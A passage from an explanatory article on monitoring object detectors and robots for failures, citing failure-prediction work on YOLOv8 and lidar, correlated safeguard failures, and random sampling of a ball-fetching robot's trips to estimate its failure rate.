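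Other monitors try to predict the detector's mistakes directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general vision model, and treats disagreement as a warning that YOLOv8 may have missed a person. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all images. With cartoons, it found only 19.3% even after filtering, so the monitor is least useful when images look very different from its training data. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector over a sequence of scans, because failures often develop gradually. The ball's background would also change gradually as the robot approached the grass.

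None of these monitors shows that the ball came back. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that several safeguards can fail together if they share a sensor or a model, and that reaching a safe state does not mean the robot has completed its task. A program that confirmed each delivery by looking for green at the robot's base would report success every time, because the base is a patch of green grass. The check needs a different source of information, such as a person who looks at the mat or a lidar sensor that measures the ball's shape.

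Checking a random sample of trips takes less time than watching them all. The figure of 29 applies here too. If the ball is on the mat after each of 29 randomly chosen trips, a failure rate above about 10% is unlikely under current conditions. A new floor or a new ball would require another sample. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, likewise requires manufacturers to keep monitoring automated cars in the field, because new risks can appear as the surroundings change.
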